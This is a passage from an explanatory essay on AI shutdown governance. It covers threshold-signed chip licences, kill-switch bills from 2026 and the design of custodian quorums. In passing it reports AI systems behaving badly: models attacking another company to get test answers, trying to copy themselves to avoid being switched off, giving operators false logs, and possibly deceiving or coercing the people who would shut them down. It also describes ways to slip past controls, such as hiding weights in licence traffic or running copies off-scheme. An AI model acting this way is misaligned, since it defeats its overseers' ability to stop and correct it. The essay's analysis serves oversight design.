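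One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the issuer a copy. Each month the block selects 50 of them at random, and a licence is valid if it contains those bits. After about 100 licences the owner has seen at most half of the secret, so to forge the next one they would have to guess about 25 bits. At one guess a second, this takes about a year.

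Custodians could hold separate Shamir shares of each bit and reconstruct only the 50 that a block requires. Petrie does not discuss this combination, but it would restore perfect secrecy for the remaining bits. However, the chip also stores the secret, and an attacker with good equipment might read it there.

### Two billion licences a day

To calculate how often a nonce might repeat, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

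Only computers can sign this fast. Assuming one processor core produces 2,000 signature shares a second, each custodian needs 12 cores.

The custodians could let servers sign every request that satisfies agreed rules. The chips would then keep running until n − k + 1 custodians turned their servers off, whereas without automation the chips stop if the custodians do not act. A custodian who is undecided, on holiday or under pressure from a government therefore counts as approving the requests. The servers also have to be online all day, so a hacker can reach the shares more easily than if they were on smartcards in a safe, and a fault that takes down n − k + 1 servers could stop a million chips.

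Rules for when custodians should sign are also hard to write. Connolly and colleagues warn against signers who act as "signing oracles" and approve any message they receive. In chip licensing, each message is a random number, or nonce, that does not show which chip produced it, who owns the chip or what it is running. A company with 10,000 registered chips could leave 1,000 of them idle and submit nonces from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. The custodians would need other evidence to detect this, such as inspections or signed statements from the chips.

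Alternatively, the custodians could sign many requests at once. Their software hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The custodians sign that hash, and each block receives the signature and the hashes that link its own nonce to the signed hash. For a billion nonces, each block receives 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and would need extra circuitry to check them.

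Two signatures a day would then be enough, and people could take part again. But they would be approving a 16-gigabyte list of random numbers that they could not read. Refusing to sign would stop every chip on the list, so a custodian who objected to one company would need that company's chips in a separate batch. One batch per chip would allow finer control, but it would again require 23 signatures a second and therefore automation.

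Longer licences reduce the signing load but slow the shutdown. With monthly licences, the custodians would sign about 390 times a second, but a chip could run for a month after they withdrew consent. It could run even longer if its owner left it switched on but idle, because the allowance counts operations, not days, and the unused part could be saved for later.

The requests also send data out of the data centre. A thousand nonces take up 16 kilobytes, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 3.2 gigabytes a day and reach a 10-gigabyte limit on outgoing data in just over three days. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a thief could hide pieces of the model among the requests. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may object to sending this data.

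### Rules that a quorum can change

The licences described so far only switch chips on or off. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also let a quorum decide what the chips may do. A separate processor checks the AI chip's work and blocks anything that breaks the current rules, such as training a very large model without safety tests. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with this hardware built in would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

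Different changes can have different thresholds, so a new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a small adjustment to a limit needs fewer signatures. Each licence can specify the oldest version the chip may still run, to stop owners from ignoring new rules. A secure clock in the device measures how long a licence lasts, so licences can arrive over a one-way connection and no nonces have to leave the building.

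An update can also change who the custodians are and how many of them must sign. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such hardware, Dalrymple (2025) calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". Such updates would let one country start the system and others join later without new chips. Dalrymple also wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, in case of an emergency.

This flexibility threatens the minority. If three of five custodians can change the membership, they can expel the other two, even if those two were promised the power to block decisions together with a third. Requiring all five signatures for membership changes prevents this, but then any one custodian can block every change indefinitely. Updates could also permanently rule out certain later changes, as Dalrymple proposes.

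Threshold signatures would make such a takeover harder to notice. Any three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme can reconstruct the key and share it again among people of their choice, and the public key on the chips would stay the same. If the device stores a list of separate public keys instead, membership can change only through an update that everyone can inspect. Separate signatures are therefore better for rare changes to the rules, while threshold signatures are better for licences, which are issued constantly.

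Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Under a k-of-n vote, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a decision alone, not n − k as they write. In their preferred arrangement, every approver must sign each new rule, and each set of rules expires after, say, three months. All the chips would lock when the rules expired, so a state could refuse to sign anything until the others met its demands. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips would have the most to gain, since only its rivals' chips would stop.

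To prevent this, a majority of approvers could extend the old rules without agreeing on new ones. With five approvers, one can still block a change, but it takes three to shut everything down. But three states could then publicly sign a stricter set of rules, secretly extend the old set, and keep using it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

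## Emergency shutdown laws and the speed of a quorum

Chips that stop without a signed licence exist only as designs. The lawmakers who took up AI shutdowns in 2026 considered simpler arrangements, in which a company keeps the means to turn off its own model and an official may have the power to order it to. Their immediate reason was an incident in July. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI disclosed its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

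### The House bill

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model used only by a company's own staff therefore seems to fall outside the bill.

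The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

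- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission

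None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The department could reply that the test stopped being structured once the models broke out of it.

An order takes effect immediately. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and, apart from these appeals, no procedure for lifting one.

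The bill allows fines of up to $20 million for each day that a company violates the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Press accounts differ on the penalties, and the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum of $20 million per violation. Under the bill's daily maximum, violating the emergency provisions for thirty days could cost a company $600 million. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

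The bill does not mention keys, so it neither requires nor forbids splitting them. A company could give outside custodians shares of a stop key, but if they refused to sign, the company could not obey a shutdown order and could face the daily fine. Their refusal might also count as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, which is a covered incident. The bill also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights, so custodians could not comply by destroying their shares of the only decryption key.

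Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee on 15 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Other proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act, apparently Senate bill 5417, would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch, but would leave the switch with the companies. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes an attempt by its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, to speed the bill through on 16 September by unanimous consent. This procedure is in effect an n-of-n scheme, because any senator can block it, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. He objected that such an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and the software doctors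 use to check prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before the attempt that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that tells state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Five days later he named four advisers. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a mandatory emergency shutoff and independent inspectors inside AI companies among the proposals under consideration. California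 has therefore not yet decided who could order a shutdown. Neither this announcement nor Kennedy's public description of his bill mentions shared keys.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also lists a kill switch bill by Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey.

### Who decides, and how many

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who should be able to trigger a shutdown, what it should turn off and when it is justified. A threshold scheme can answer only the first question, but it allows more answers than a choice between the company and the government.

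The main argument against giving one authority the shutdown power is that the authority could use it to punish a company or help that company's rivals. This risk exists even without a new law. About a month before the July incident, the US Department of Commerce temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models through export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Requiring several custodians to sign a stop order would prevent one department from acting alone.

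Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they would lose business and help their competitors. A company should therefore not hold enough shares of a stop key to block a shutdown order by itself.

For speed, the threshold should be as low as possible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people would have to decide whether a shutdown was warranted, perhaps before they had all the information. That decision takes longer when more people have to be convinced.

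A simple calculation shows how much these aims conflict. Suppose five custodians act independently, and each has a 50 per cent chance of acting on a real alarm within an hour and a 2 per cent chance per year of ordering a stop without good reason.

| Signatures needed to stop | Chance of a stop within an hour | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year | Refusals that block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
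| 1 | 97% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.38% | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 5 | 3% | Almost zero | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from three to one nearly doubles the chance of a prompt stop but makes an unjustified stop more than 1,200 times as likely. On these invented figures, two signatures look like a good compromise. The best threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish narrow interventions, such as disconnecting a single chip, from broad ones, such as disconnecting a whole data centre. One custodian could be allowed to order a narrow intervention, while a broad one might need three.

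A low threshold has another advantage if the model is the adversary. Jeff Colgan of Brown University and three colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down. To prevent a stop order, it would have to win over three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme, but all five if one signature were enough.

### One to pause, three to resume

Stopping and restarting don't need the same threshold. In an asymmetric design, any one custodian can pause the model, but a quorum must agree before it runs again. With five custodians, it could work like this:

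1. Each custodian has a separate signing key for pause orders. The machines store all five public keys and stop the model when they receive one valid order.
2. The machines give each pause a new number.
3. To restart the model, three custodians jointly sign a message that contains this number, using shares of a sixth key. The machines check the signature and resume.

The number prevents the operator from reusing an old permission to resume. Only the sixth key needs secret sharing. The pause keys are separate so that everyone can see who stopped the model.

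Under a licence that needs all five signatures, any custodian could also stop the model, but an illness or a lost share could stop it by accident. Under the asymmetric design, a pause requires a deliberate order, and the model can resume even if two custodians are missing.

The two kinds of key also need different protection. A thief with a pause key can interrupt the service but can't read the weights or restart a dangerous model. Custodians can therefore keep pause keys on devices they carry, for quick use, and store their shares of the resume key on smartcards in a safe.

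The House bill has a similar asymmetry. Either the company or the Secretary could stop a model, so it could run only while neither objected, unless a court overruled the Secretary. But there are only two parties, so nobody else can vote to resume.

The design's weakness is that one custodian can halt the service at will. Three others can restart it, but the first can then pause it again. If pausing takes a minute and assembling a quorum takes two days, one custodian could keep the model off almost permanently. A foreign state could do this during a trade dispute, or a government could force its own regulator to do so.

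Limits on pausing would help. For example, each custodian could be allowed to pause the model once a month, for three days unless a quorum extends the pause. One hostile custodian could still stop the service for 36 days a year, timing the pauses to do the most harm. A shorter limit would reduce the damage, but a dangerous model might then restart before the custodians had met. Alternatively, three custodians could suspend the pause key of one who misused it. Only four of the five custodians could then pause the model for a while, which is probably the smaller risk.

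A pause can also be partial. The House bill directs the Secretary to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. If a single custodian could order only the move to a backup or earlier version, a hospital that relied on the model would keep some service while the other custodians decided whether to shut the model down.

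### Thirty-five seconds or three days

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central internal system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The officers who guard the internet's root key need 48 to 72 hours to reach an emergency ceremony, about 5,000 to 7,400 times as long as 35 seconds. The single machine on which aistack served Kimi K3 would produce about 4,300 tokens in 35 seconds and 21 million in 48 hours.

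The comparison makes quorums look somewhat slower than they need to be. OpenAI's 35-second figure starts when someone gives the order and excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Most of the root officers' time is spent on travel, which a shutdown quorum could avoid. Three on-call custodians with their keys at hand could produce a threshold signature within seconds of agreeing, but they might still need minutes or hours to agree, especially at night or across time zones.

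Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. A quorum would have to sign 1,440 such messages a day, so the custodians would again need servers that sign automatically. They would have to notice that something was wrong before they turned those servers off.

The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A Secretary who relied on these reports could learn of a fast-moving incident two weeks late, and no choice of threshold would make up for that delay. Custodians who are supposed to act within minutes need their own access to the monitoring data.

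### When nobody can carry out the order

An authorised order may also have no effect. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They place cutting the power last of six steps because it is the most costly and least precise.

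| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
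| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been hacked |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and data-centre companies | One connection is overlooked, or the legal powers do not fit |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

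A quorum's stop key has the same limitation. Its signature proves that enough custodians agreed, but someone has to run machines that check it and act on it. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the developer. An operator who can replace the software that checks stop orders can ignore an order even if all five custodians approve it.

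Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, adapts them for cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. The developer's licence sets rules for the firm but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Five custodians who relied on the firm's logs would see nothing wrong. The House bill might not help much either, because a mid-sized firm may well earn less than $500 million from the system, and the developer has no way to shut the agent down.

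No key can stop a copy that runs on hardware outside the scheme, even if one custodian could pause every registered machine within 35 seconds. The copy may belong to a licensee, a thief or a foreign government, or the model may have made it. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet to avoid being switched off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites could hide a copy than could have produced the model. Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system in one place can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but stopping it worldwide would be almost impossible.
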